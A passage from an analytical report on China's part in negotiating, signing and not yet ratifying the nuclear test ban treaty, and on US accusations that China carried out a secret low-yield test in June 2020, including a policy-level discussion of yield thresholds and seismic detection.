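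Sha was still repeating the demand in March 1996, and China gave it up that summer. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the clause China got in return. Every ten years, if any member asks, a review conference may consider whether to permit underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Permission would require an amendment, which a single opposing vote can defeat, so the clause is worth very little.

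China also wanted the treaty to address the use of nuclear weapons. In the month the talks opened, it sent the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty promising that none of them would use nuclear weapons first, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In Geneva, it proposed a paragraph in the test ban's preamble urging states to make such agreements. The idea matched China's own policy, and a general promise would have made it safer for China, with its smaller and less developed arsenal, to stop testing. The other four refused, and the final treaty has no such pledge. China has continued to press for one elsewhere, most recently in a working paper of July 2024.

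A third dispute was over whether a government could use its own intelligence to demand an inspection. Some countries, above all the United States, watch other countries' test sites with their own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Russia wanted this information to supplement the treaty's own network, which would keep the network cheap. China and Pakistan strongly opposed using it, and many non-aligned countries had doubts, because a country with superior intelligence could choose which suspicions to raise and which to ignore.

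China proposed that the treaty organisation instead operate its own satellites, along with sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Most delegations believed that China's main aim was to keep American intelligence out, according to the Acronym Institute. In March 1996 Sha signalled that China would review its position on the satellites and sensors. The final treaty lets a government base an inspection request on its own technical information, provided that it collected this in line with international law. China therefore failed to exclude information gathered by other governments, but it can still object to evidence from spying.

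The argument over inspections themselves lasted longer. Radioactive evidence fades, so inspectors have to arrive quickly. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be rare. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the executive council voted to stop it, whereas China wanted two-thirds of the council to vote in favour first. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 of the 51 members. China held out, and in August the negotiators raised the number to 30, halfway between 26 and the 34 that China wanted.

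Finally, China insisted that the treaty should take effect only when every country able to carry out a nuclear test had joined. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists these as the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. China had fought a border war with India in 1962 and did not want to give up testing for good while India kept the option. Britain and Russia also insisted on the condition. The treaty included it, with a longer list of 44 countries. India objected that other governments had no right to make its membership a condition, and blocked the treaty in Geneva.

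### Delay or ordinary bargaining?

Many negotiators suspected that China was stalling. In October 1995 the Acronym Institute reported that they feared China would prolong the talks past the American election in November 1996 by demanding that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. A Republican president might then reject the treaty, and the United States would get the blame. Gill and Medeiros also think China's early positions probably served to give its testing programme more time. They point out that China made its key concessions shortly after announcing in early June 1996 that it would carry out only one more test.

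China did not want an early treaty. Its delegates often complained of being rushed, and when they repeated the target of 1996, they made clear that they meant no earlier. The most important delay came in the summer of 1994. The committee's chairman, the Mexican ambassador Miguel Marín Bosch, was preparing a clean draft so that governments could agree on a treaty before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of April 1995. France led the opposition to the draft, Britain joined it, and China objected with more restraint. Marín Bosch withdrew the draft and asked for a list of everyone's proposals, which came to 93 pages.

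If the treaty had been ready in April 1995, China would have had to defy it or give up its last four test dates, when it fired the devices that were probably for its lightest warhead. But France was mainly responsible for delaying the treaty. China's part fits well with what UNIDIR calls "slipstreaming", which means keeping quiet while another delegation defends a position you share.

The dates of China's concessions are better evidence of its motives than its delegates' tone. If China made a demand only to gain time for its last tests, it should have dropped the demand once the tests were over. It gave up its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, the only one that could have permitted more explosions under the treaty, just as its testing programme was ending. But it was still fighting over the vote needed to approve inspections in August 1996, after its last test on 29 July. Neither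 that dispute nor the list of countries that had to join could have given its weapons designers more time.

China made at least one concession before it finished testing. In March 1996, with two test dates still to come, it withdrew its own definition of a nuclear weapon test and accepted the wording that became Article I, though it still wanted the exemption for peaceful explosions. Other nuclear powers also made awkward demands. The United States asked in August 1994 for an easy way to leave the treaty after ten years but dropped the idea the following January. France and Britain asked for occasional safety tests and withdrew the proposal only days before the conference of April 1995.

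China probably used its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions partly to gain time and partly as something to trade away. Its positions on intelligence, inspections and membership look like ordinary bargaining by a secretive country that expected the United States to suspect it. Most of the evidence for deliberate delay comes from people who wanted a ban quickly, and a government can drag out negotiations without intending to wreck them.

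### Why Beijing signed

Zou's account carries weight because she was a negotiator and a soldier. The biographical note in her *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999) describes her as a senior colonel in the army department responsible for weapons. In her earlier study, she says China wanted to keep up with a worldwide trend towards cooperation and nuclear reductions, besides having an economic motive and wishing to show good faith. She adds that China had already built an effective force for self-defence and did not intend to use it first, so it had less need for further tests.

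These reasons are plausible, but they are close to the government's own statement of July 1996, and Zou was explaining her government's decision to foreigners. Gill and Medeiros, who interviewed officials in Beijing, describe a fierce argument inside the government. Much of the army and the weapons laboratories thought China was not technically ready to sign. They worried that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing, through a costly research programme, and might later build missile defences that China's untested future warheads could not get through.

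Some senior civilians also had doubts. In January 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. Sha took this case to the military leadership. The army was not united, and Zou had written as early as January 1994 that a test ban was bound to come. The country's leaders sided with the diplomats.

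It is unclear when China's leaders decided to join the treaty. Gill and Medeiros infer from China's repeated promises to conclude it by 1996 that the leaders had agreed in principle by 1993 or earlier. UNIDIR suggests that China entered the talks without having definitely decided to join and had to face the question in 1996. Wu's remark fits the later date better, at least for the decision to accept the treaty's terms. A government could promise to help conclude a treaty while it waited to see what the treaty contained.

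Johnston's study of Chinese diplomacy, mentioned earlier, describes three processes that can lead governments to cooperate when cooperation does not increase their power. In mimicking, diplomats copy what others do in an unfamiliar institution. In persuasion, they come to believe the others are right. In social influence, they still disagree but go along because they want approval and fear disgrace. Johnston explains China's signature on the test ban mainly by social influence.

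His reasoning is partly a process of elimination. The treaty would hold China back more than it would the United States or Russia, so security doesn't explain the signature. Nobody offered China a large reward for signing. But as more countries came to favour the treaty, refusing became more embarrassing. By the end of 1995, Gill and Medeiros note, China felt compelled to oppose a UN resolution urging a halt to testing. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, west of Lop Nur, lodged formal protests, and China's president, Jiang Zemin, had to reassure them publicly about the environment.

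*Coercive Engagement*, a book chapter on American policy towards China, shares Johnston's starting point but rejects the idea that China had absorbed new values. It attributes the signature to "rhetorical coercion", in which other governments hold a state to promises it has already made in public. China had called for complete nuclear disarmament since its first test in 1964, so it could hardly refuse a treaty that most of the developing world saw as a step in that direction. If Johnston is right, a large enough group of states can draw China into an agreement on a new subject, but if the chapter is right, they also need an earlier Chinese promise to cite.

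Johnston's case has weaknesses. The treaty may have harmed China's security less than he assumes, because China had very probably finished its main warhead by July 1996. Signing also committed China to less than it appeared to. Gill and Medeiros think China's leaders may have agreed in principle on the understanding that China could keep testing until the treaty took legal effect, or could use the exemption for peaceful explosions. The treaty also stopped American, Russian and potentially Indian designers from testing, which benefited China even if its own designers lost more.

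Money played some part too. Japan froze its grants to China after the test of May 1995 and restored them in March 1997. After the July 1996 test, it considered also freezing its cheap loans, which made up most of its aid, but did not. Once China had declared its moratorium and signed, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package worth about $5.3 billion, which is the nearest thing to a payment for signing. But Japan froze the grants long after China had promised to help finish the treaty, and China tested three more times during the freeze. Money may have made stopping more attractive in 1996, but it cannot have been the main reason.

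Fear of isolation therefore remains the best explanation of why China signed on the first day instead of holding out. But by then its weapons designers had nearly finished the work they most wanted to do, and nobody can tell whether the same fear would have been enough in 1992, before they had tested the new warheads. Outside pressure is not known to have prevented any Chinese test, except perhaps one that some analysts believe China called off in autumn 1995. Pressure did affect the timing of the May 1995 test. The Chinese military had planned it for early that month, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers say they persuaded Beijing to wait until the conference was over.

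### Forty-four ratifications

The CTBT takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named countries ratifies it. The negotiators listed the countries that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Geneva conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list covered every country they thought could test a weapon, without singling any out, but it also lets any of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. Nine ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

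President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in September 1997. In January 1998 Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told him that it was very low on the committee's list of priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which let opponents argue that the treaty would not stop anyone. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed 67 votes in favour.

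China had been moving towards ratification that year, but with growing reservations, and it had begun to attach conditions before the Senate rejected the treaty. On 26 March 1999 Jiang Zemin promised in Geneva that his government would soon submit the treaty to China's legislature. NATO had begun bombing Yugoslavia two days before, without the approval of the UN Security Council, and in May American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 6 October, a week before the Senate vote, Sha told a conference in Vienna that China would try to speed up ratification, according to Xinhua's *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999). He said this would depend on a review of the treaty and of "the international security environment", and warned that American missile defence plans and NATO's bombing campaign would discourage countries that were thinking of ratifying.

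By September 2005 the government had submitted the treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves treaties between the legislature's annual sessions. Chinese ambassador Zhang Yishan said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Zhang Yishan* (2005) that the government was actively promoting early ratification and the work was proceeding "in a serious and orderly fashion". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still promised to "continue to promote the ratification" in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010).

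The government has since changed its wording. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it wrote that it had promoted "domestic preparatory work" for carrying out the treaty. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed significant progress in those preparations in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Both documents support the treaty's early entry into force, which cannot happen unless China ratifies, but their passages on the test ban don't mention China's ratification or the Standing Committee. The change could be accidental, though governments choose such phrases carefully, and Chinese officials had used the word "ratification" for over a decade.

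The long delay in ratifying the test ban is very unlikely to be the legislature's own choice, since the Standing Committee does not defy the party leadership. China took only about four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, from January 1993 to April 1997, even though UNIDIR describes that treaty's verification rules as the most intrusive in the history of multilateral arms control.

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000, less than nine months after the American Senate rejected it, and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was only putting itself in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does. In a joint statement published by the Arms Control Association in May 2026, non-governmental organisations called the withdrawal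 cynical. The withdrawal made China's position less conspicuous, because the three countries with the largest arsenals now have the same legal status under the treaty.

### The monitoring stations

China has attended every meeting of the commission that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. It agreed to host 12 of the 337 facilities in the treaty's monitoring network: six seismic stations, three stations that sample the air for radioactivity, two infrasound stations and a laboratory. It says it has been the second-largest contributor to the commission's budget since 2020, and that it pays in full and on time. The commission bases contributions on the scale the UN uses for its own dues, so China's rank mostly reflects the size of its economy.

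The CTBTO certifies a station only after checking that its equipment meets the treaty's standards and sends reliable data. It did not certify a Chinese station until December 2016, twenty years after China signed. By April 2026 it had certified six and begun work on two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai. China had built all its stations except an infrasound station in Beijing, for which it was still choosing a site.

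The five Chinese monitoring stations that the CTBTO had certified by 2018 stopped sending data to Vienna that year and resumed only in August 2019. The US State Department accused China of blocking the data. The CTBTO confirmed the interruption and said the stations had resumed after it opened talks with their operators about post-certification contracts. China broke no rule, because signatories have no legal duty to send data until the treaty is in force, but a gap of a year or more at every certified station at once is hard to explain by technical faults.

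None of the 12 facilities is in Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nur, and the network monitors the test site mainly from stations in other countries. China's record as a host is therefore weak evidence about what happens at Lop Nur, but it does show that Beijing wants a place in the treaty organisation. Taking part gives China data from the whole network and a say in the inspection rules, while no inspector can yet demand access to its territory.

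### Waiting for Washington, or keeping a way out?

Chinese commentators blame the United States for the delay. A contributor to China Daily (2014) recalled that the United States had pressed Britain, France and China to stop testing, but that its own Senate then refused to ratify the treaty and the George W. Bush administration said it would not try again. The Trump administration has also said that it will not ask the Senate for approval, and in October 2025 Trump suggested that he would order new tests (Kimball, 2025). *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that American officials criticized the treaty as unverifiable at a meeting on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in October 2026.

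The chemical weapons treaty is some evidence that China waits for Washington. China and the United States handed in their ratifications on the same day, 25 April 1997, but the treaty was due to take effect four days later, and both countries wanted to be members from the start. Russia's ratification of the test ban in 2000 is evidence against the idea, since it shows that a nuclear power could ratify without the Americans.

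The rival explanation is that China wants to be free to test again. Its designers have more to gain from new tests than American designers do, and breaking a test ban does more political damage to a country that has ratified it. If China ratified and the United States then resumed testing, Beijing would have to withdraw its ratification, as Russia did, before it could test without embarrassment. The US accusation that China tested in June 2020, if true, fits this explanation.

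The 44-country rule is a problem for both explanations. If China ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still not be in force, because eight other countries on the list would not have ratified it. China would have almost the same legal duties as now, and foreign inspectors would have no more right to visit Lop Nur. Ratifying before the United States would therefore put China at little disadvantage, contrary to the first explanation. China also doesn't need to withhold ratification to keep inspectors out, because inspections can't begin until the other countries, including India and North Korea, ratify too. Even if the treaty were in force, China could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger.

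China has most likely delayed because ratifying would bring it little beyond praise and would give up the chance to use its own ratification to influence Washington's. China's concern for its image also fits this explanation. Refusing to sign in 1996 would have left it almost alone with India, but the social pressure weakened after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, because China could then point to a more powerful country that had refused.

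If the United States ratified and China followed within a year or two, as Sha believes it would, the explanation that China is waiting for the United States would be right. If China instead set new conditions, such as limits on missile defence, the suspicion that it wants a way out would be much stronger. But 67 senators are very unlikely to vote for the treaty soon, so China can maintain its promise to support the ban without having that promise tested.

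Smaller steps could provide evidence sooner. In May 2026 Britain, France and the United States proposed that the five nuclear powers discuss ways to build confidence in the monitoring of very small tests. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed with China an exchange of visits to test sites, and that Beijing had suggested visits to weapons laboratories instead. Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had made no such proposal. Their denial did not rule out test-site visits. If China accepted them, the claim that it stays out of the treaty to hide activity at Lop Nur would be much weaker.

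China's leaders could also have the Standing Committee approve the treaty now and delay handing in the formal document until the US Senate acts. This would leave China as free as it is today and put the blame for the delay on Washington. If they are only waiting for the Americans, it is hard to see why they have not done this.

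## US claims of secret testing since 1996

Some American politicians and officials have suspected since at least 1999 that China never entirely stopped testing. For most of that time they spoke of possibilities and concerns, but in February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on a specific day. The importance of the charge depends on the size of the alleged tests, because an experiment can break the zero-yield rule while releasing less energy than the chemical explosive that drives it.

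### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions without defining them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the negotiators shared an understanding that the treaty bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes.

The United States adopted zero yield only in 1995, when President Clinton chose it. In 1993 the Pentagon had wanted a treaty that allowed tests of up to 500 tons, according to Schneider. Paul Robinson, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, recalled in 2012 that the American laboratories had asked in 1995 for a limit somewhat below one kiloton, so that they could check whether the first stage of a two-stage warhead worked. Drell and colleagues saw some value in such tests but pointed out that they would help maintain old warheads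 only if they went on indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a cap on the size of tests.

Some Russian officials interpreted the treaty more loosely. In 1999 the CIA reported that Viktor Mikhaylov, Russia's first deputy minister for atomic energy, and others were considering hydronuclear experiments, which they said the treaty allowed. In these experiments, explosives compress the plutonium just enough to start a chain reaction that dies out almost at once. Schneider writes that Russia apparently counts an explosion as a nuclear test only if it releases energy equal to at least one ton of TNT.

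In *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (Brumfiel, 2026), arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis says that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China had joined Russia in weakening a joint statement by the five powers that would have affirmed that they all understood zero yield the same way. If Ashley was right, China either interpreted the ban more loosely or wanted to keep the option of doing so.

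Outsiders can hardly tell a lawful subcritical experiment from a banned hydronuclear one. Drell and colleagues define a hydronuclear test as one that releases less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. By Garwin's figure of 17 kilotons per kilogram of metal split, that limit corresponds to splitting about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium. The Soviet Union carried out some of its experiments inside steel vessels called Kolbas. According to Ford, these could contain explosions with a combined chemical and nuclear energy of up to 50 kilograms of TNT. An experiment inside one barely shakes the ground, and the vessel holds in the radioactive gas.

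Drell and colleagues concluded that verifying a very low limit would require cooperative monitoring at the test site. Instruments could count the neutrons from each experiment without exposing secret design features. No foreign government has such instruments at Lop Nur.

### What a small test can teach

The table combines the findings of Drell and colleagues with those of the National Research Council's 2012 study, which Liang summarises.

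| Nuclear yield | What designers can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical) | How weapon materials behave under explosive pressure | No chain reaction to study |
| Under four pounds | Whether an accidental detonation would set off a nuclear reaction; some faults in computer codes; whether some unboosted designs work | Designers must drastically alter the implosion |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting; how to make low-yield unboosted weapons | Can mislead about performance at full yield |
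| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Whether improved, compact and some untested designs work; at about 500 tons, whether the boost gas ignites | Does not show the secondary burning |

Specialists disagree about how useful the smallest tests are. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, believed tests of less than one ton could give high confidence in how a weapon performs at low yield. Drell and colleagues found no persuasive case that hydronuclear tests would reveal small changes in American warheads. But that judgment relied partly on the long American test record, so it probably understates the value of hydronuclear tests to China's designers.

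A yield of a few tons is much more than a safety check requires and far too little to show boosting. A designer might still choose it to study early fission or develop a very small unboosted weapon.

In the 1990s, the Pentagon and the American laboratories wanted to keep tests with yields of a few hundred tons. Such tests would suit a country that is developing a new primary for a miniaturised warhead and can no longer test it at full size. That makes the American claim about China's plans plausible, but it isn't evidence that a test took place.

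An explosion of that size can also be an accident. In a fully compressed core, the energy released grows from four pounds of TNT to 500 tons in about 18 doublings, which take less than a fifth of a microsecond. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that a warhead that failed a safety test could exceed its predicted yield and release the energy of a few hundred tons of TNT. China might therefore assign a yield of that size to a safety test as a precaution. Panda's less benign explanation was that China wants to test new designs, perhaps for hypersonic missiles.

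### Suspicion without accusation, 1999 to 2025

In 1999 the Cox committee, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, wrote that tests for China's next generation of warheads "may be continuing" at Lop Nur. Schneider adds that a bipartisan commission on US nuclear strategy brought up Chinese and Russian testing in 2009. Neither group named a date or a yield for a Chinese test.

The Trump administration took up the subject in 2019. Ashley said in May that China continued to use explosive containment chambers, steel vessels like the Kolbas, at its test site. Such vessels are also useful for lawful subcritical experiments because they keep plutonium from escaping. In June his agency said China's activities raised questions in relation to the zero-yield moratorium of the United States, Britain and France.

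In its August 2019 annual report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments, the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". This could describe subcritical work, and Liang notes that the department did not conclude that China had violated the CTBT.

The June 2020 report listed four reasons for suspicion: China was possibly preparing to use Lop Nur all year, it was using containment chambers, it was excavating extensively, and it was not being open about its activities, including by blocking data from its monitoring stations. The department said these "raise concerns" about China's adherence to zero yield, which it again described as the standard that the United States, Britain and France applied to their own moratoria. This wording did not accuse China of breaking a promise, since it left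 open whether China had ever made the same one.

Ford, who helped prepare the 2020 report, writes that he and his colleagues had permission to publish only this much about China. They put additional information in a classified annex. They finished drafting before 22 June 2020, so they could not have based the concern on the explosion that the United States now alleges took place that day.

Sources disagree about what the State Department reported after that. Schneider writes that covert Russian and Chinese testing appeared in its last six reports, including all four under President Joe Biden. But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes that the April 2025 report did not mention Chinese testing, and neither did the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces. When DiNanno made his accusation in February 2026, he cited the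 yearly reports only for Russia. Schneider's count is therefore probably right about Russia but wrong about China, at least for the latest report.

### The accusation

On 30 October 2025, just before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". In the post, quoted by Good Morning America, he gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason. Days later he told CBS that China and Russia tested deep underground, where people don't know exactly what is happening. "You feel a little bit of a vibration," he said. He gave no date, place or yield for the alleged tests. Chris Wright, his energy secretary, played down the idea that the United States would set off nuclear explosions again.

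Liang calls DiNanno's speech of 6 February 2026 the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. In the transcript circulated by the Conference on Disarmament, DiNanno made two claims that later accounts often merge. He said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and that it had been "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He did not give a yield for the 2020 test or say that China had carried out any of the tests it was allegedly preparing.

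On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state who works under DiNanno, said that the seismic signal would correspond to a yield of about ten tons if the device had been packed tightly in hard rock. If China had used decoupling, the true yield would have been larger and the United States could not calculate it from the signal. Newsday reported that Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the event was "a probable explosion". He was describing the seismic data, and Schneider reports that he had also seen other information, which the government has not published.

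Schneider quotes unnamed sources who told CNN why China might have tested in secret. They said a later American review concluded that China wanted more missiles that could carry several small warheads, and perhaps low-yield weapons for a war over Taiwan. If the review was right, China was trying to add to the work it had finished in 1996.

In March Brandon Williams, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, went further than DiNanno. According to Axios' *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026), he said that China was "clearly" testing and appeared to be doing so at "hundreds of tons of yield". DiNanno had described China as preparing for tests of that size. Williams may have known of tests that his colleagues had not disclosed, or he may have combined the two claims. The difference matters because a 500-ton test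 can show boost gas igniting, which a ten-ton test cannot.

On 24 March DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia and China "are testing at yield", which The Washington Times (2026) explains as setting off self-sustaining chain reactions that release measurable energy. He called this an intolerable disadvantage for the United States but again gave no figure for China.

### China's denials

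China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge on the day DiNanno made it. ThePrint quotes him as saying that the United States was hyping up a "so-called China nuclear threat" and was to blame for the worsening arms race. Three days later the foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies". On 11 February its spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Shen used almost the same words in Geneva on 23 February, according to The Gazette (2026).

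Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, offered the only technical argument. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) records him citing a statement by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Li said this fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless. It doesn't, because Floyd had also said the network could detect tests of about 500 tons or more, and the United States was alleging a smaller or better hidden one.

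Lin, Li and Shen all denied "nuclear explosive" or "nuclear explosion" tests. If China does not count a hydronuclear experiment as an explosion, its officials could truthfully make that denial after conducting one. They could not easily do so after a ten-ton test, which would exceed even the one-ton threshold that Schneider attributes to Russia. A disagreement over definitions might therefore explain the concerns of 2019 and 2020, but it cannot explain the accusation of 2026, and if that explosion happened, China's official account is false.

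China also presents its 30 years without a declared test as proof of its good character. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article published on the anniversary of the last test, credits the moratorium with "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

### Motive and timing

DiNanno presented the accusation as an answer to people who had asked what Trump meant by testing "on an equal basis". Trump had given that order three months before his officials published a specific reason for it. DiNanno spoke the day after New START expired, and his speech called for a new arms control system that included China. The accusation supported both the order and that call. Responsible Statecraft's *Is China really testing nuclear weapons?* argues that the administration appears to be using the accusation to push for new American tests instead of leaving a technical dispute to international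 institutions.

In 2020, too, administration officials debated whether to test in order to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* cites media reports that they considered a demonstration explosion, meant more to apply pressure than to collect data. They did not carry one out. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the 2020 compliance report for offering little evidence and noted that the administration had hinted at resuming tests.

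The accusation also came more than five and a half years after the alleged explosion. Neither Joe Biden's administration nor the Trump State Department's April 2025 report had made it publicly. PISM noted in February 2026 that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

The delay could have innocent explanations. A former senior official told CNN that the information had been declassified, and the review that CNN described took place after the event. Governments also often hold back intelligence to protect the people or instruments that collected it. The earlier statements of concern make it less likely that officials invented the whole story in 2026. Ford, who finds the claims highly credible, thinks the references to "preparing" for tests show that the Americans had more than seismic data. But he is not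 neutral, since he helped write the 2020 report and recommended small American tests to his superiors at the time.

If the accusation was a pretext for resuming US tests, the United States has not yet used it that way. DiNanno told the Senate in March that the government had not decided whether to resume testing. In May, Salem (2026) reported in *Wright* that the energy secretary saw no need for explosive tests, although he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order them. Williams had told senators in April 2025 that he would not recommend resuming explosive tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

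Officials who want to test have a reason to present weak evidence as strong. This does not make the evidence false, but it is a good reason to distrust statements that go beyond the published details, especially Williams's claim that China is already testing at yields of hundreds of tons.

Outside experts worry about what the accusation could lead to, whether or not it is true. Lewis told Brumfiel that once countries start testing there is "no real stopping point" before bigger tests and new weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August that resumed testing could lead other countries to test in response and set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

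### Talks and proposed visits in 2026

The two governments were also talking privately during their public dispute. Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and received a very positive response. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

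On 24 September the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. According to a summary of the report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, the talks took place on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed China to answer the accusation, and the Chinese denied it. The two sides discussed new verification methods and ways to reduce risks, but were not negotiating an arms control treaty. They agreed to meet again in October.

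The United States was also trying to improve its detection of nuclear tests. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to learn how to recognise low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of hidden testing China is accused of.

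*美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), gives more detail on the possible site visits that CNN reported on 6 October. The contacts were informal and fairly low-level, and mostly took place around meetings of the five nuclear powers. CNN's sources said that China had first suggested visits earlier in the year. The officials discussed visits to both laboratories and test sites.

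Senior Chinese officials denied to Arms Control Today on 9 October that the idea was China's. The Americans have a reason to say China made the offer, because it would suggest that their pressure is working, while Beijing may not want to appear to be answering an accusation it calls groundless. Diplomats can also informally suggest an idea that their government later declines to call a proposal.

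The choice of site matters more than who suggested it, because a visit to a laboratory would reveal little about what happens in the tunnels at Lop Nur. In March, according to Guancha, China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. But Yeaw said in February that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Weitz suggests that China invite an international team, including Americans, to examine the place where the 2020 signal originated. He considers this a remote possibility because China obstructed outside investigations into the origin of COVID-19.

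In May, Britain, France and the United States proposed talks on monitoring tests "of any yield", so that all five powers could be held to zero yield. This proposal has the most governments behind it. The head of the American weapons agency had suggested something similar in 2023. Arms Control Today reported that officials from the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October.

That same week, on 8 October, Yeaw gave a presentation at the UN that several diplomats called confrontational. The American mission had advertised it by saying the world had been "hoodwinked" and the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw repeated the charge about June 2020 and said the treaty's monitoring system was not fit to verify zero yield. But he acknowledged that all five powers had agreed during the negotiations that the treaty bans any test explosion with a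 self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2020 his department had described zero yield as the standard of only three of them.

Yeaw's acknowledgement strengthens the American legal case against China, because China could only have broken a standard it had accepted. The acknowledgement also makes it harder for Washington to call the norm an illusion. When the November issue of Arms Control Today went to press, none of the five governments had publicly described what they discussed in New York.

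## Was there a nuclear test on 22 June 2020?

Only one American claim about secret Chinese testing has a date, a time and a measurement that outsiders can check. The seismologists who checked it found a weak signal, but the published evidence does not show whether it came from a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or a small earthquake.

### What the instruments recorded

Yeaw set out the technical case on 17 February 2026. According to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), he gave the time as 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time (5:18 p.m. in Beijing). A CTBTO station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres (450 miles) from Lop Nur, had measured an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw, a nuclear engineer, said he had examined the data and saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion.

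The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day. Its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18, and the approximate coordinates it gave for them are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, puts both events well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Yeaw, however, had described "a singular explosion" right beside the site.

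These differences matter less than they seem to, because a single station locates weak events badly. Makanchi is an array of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Seismologists use the order in which a wave reaches the instruments to estimate the direction of its source, and the delay between the faster and slower waves to estimate the distance. At 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees in the direction moves the estimated location by more than 60 kilometres. Both signals could have come from the same spot at Lop Nur, or from two places outside the test site.

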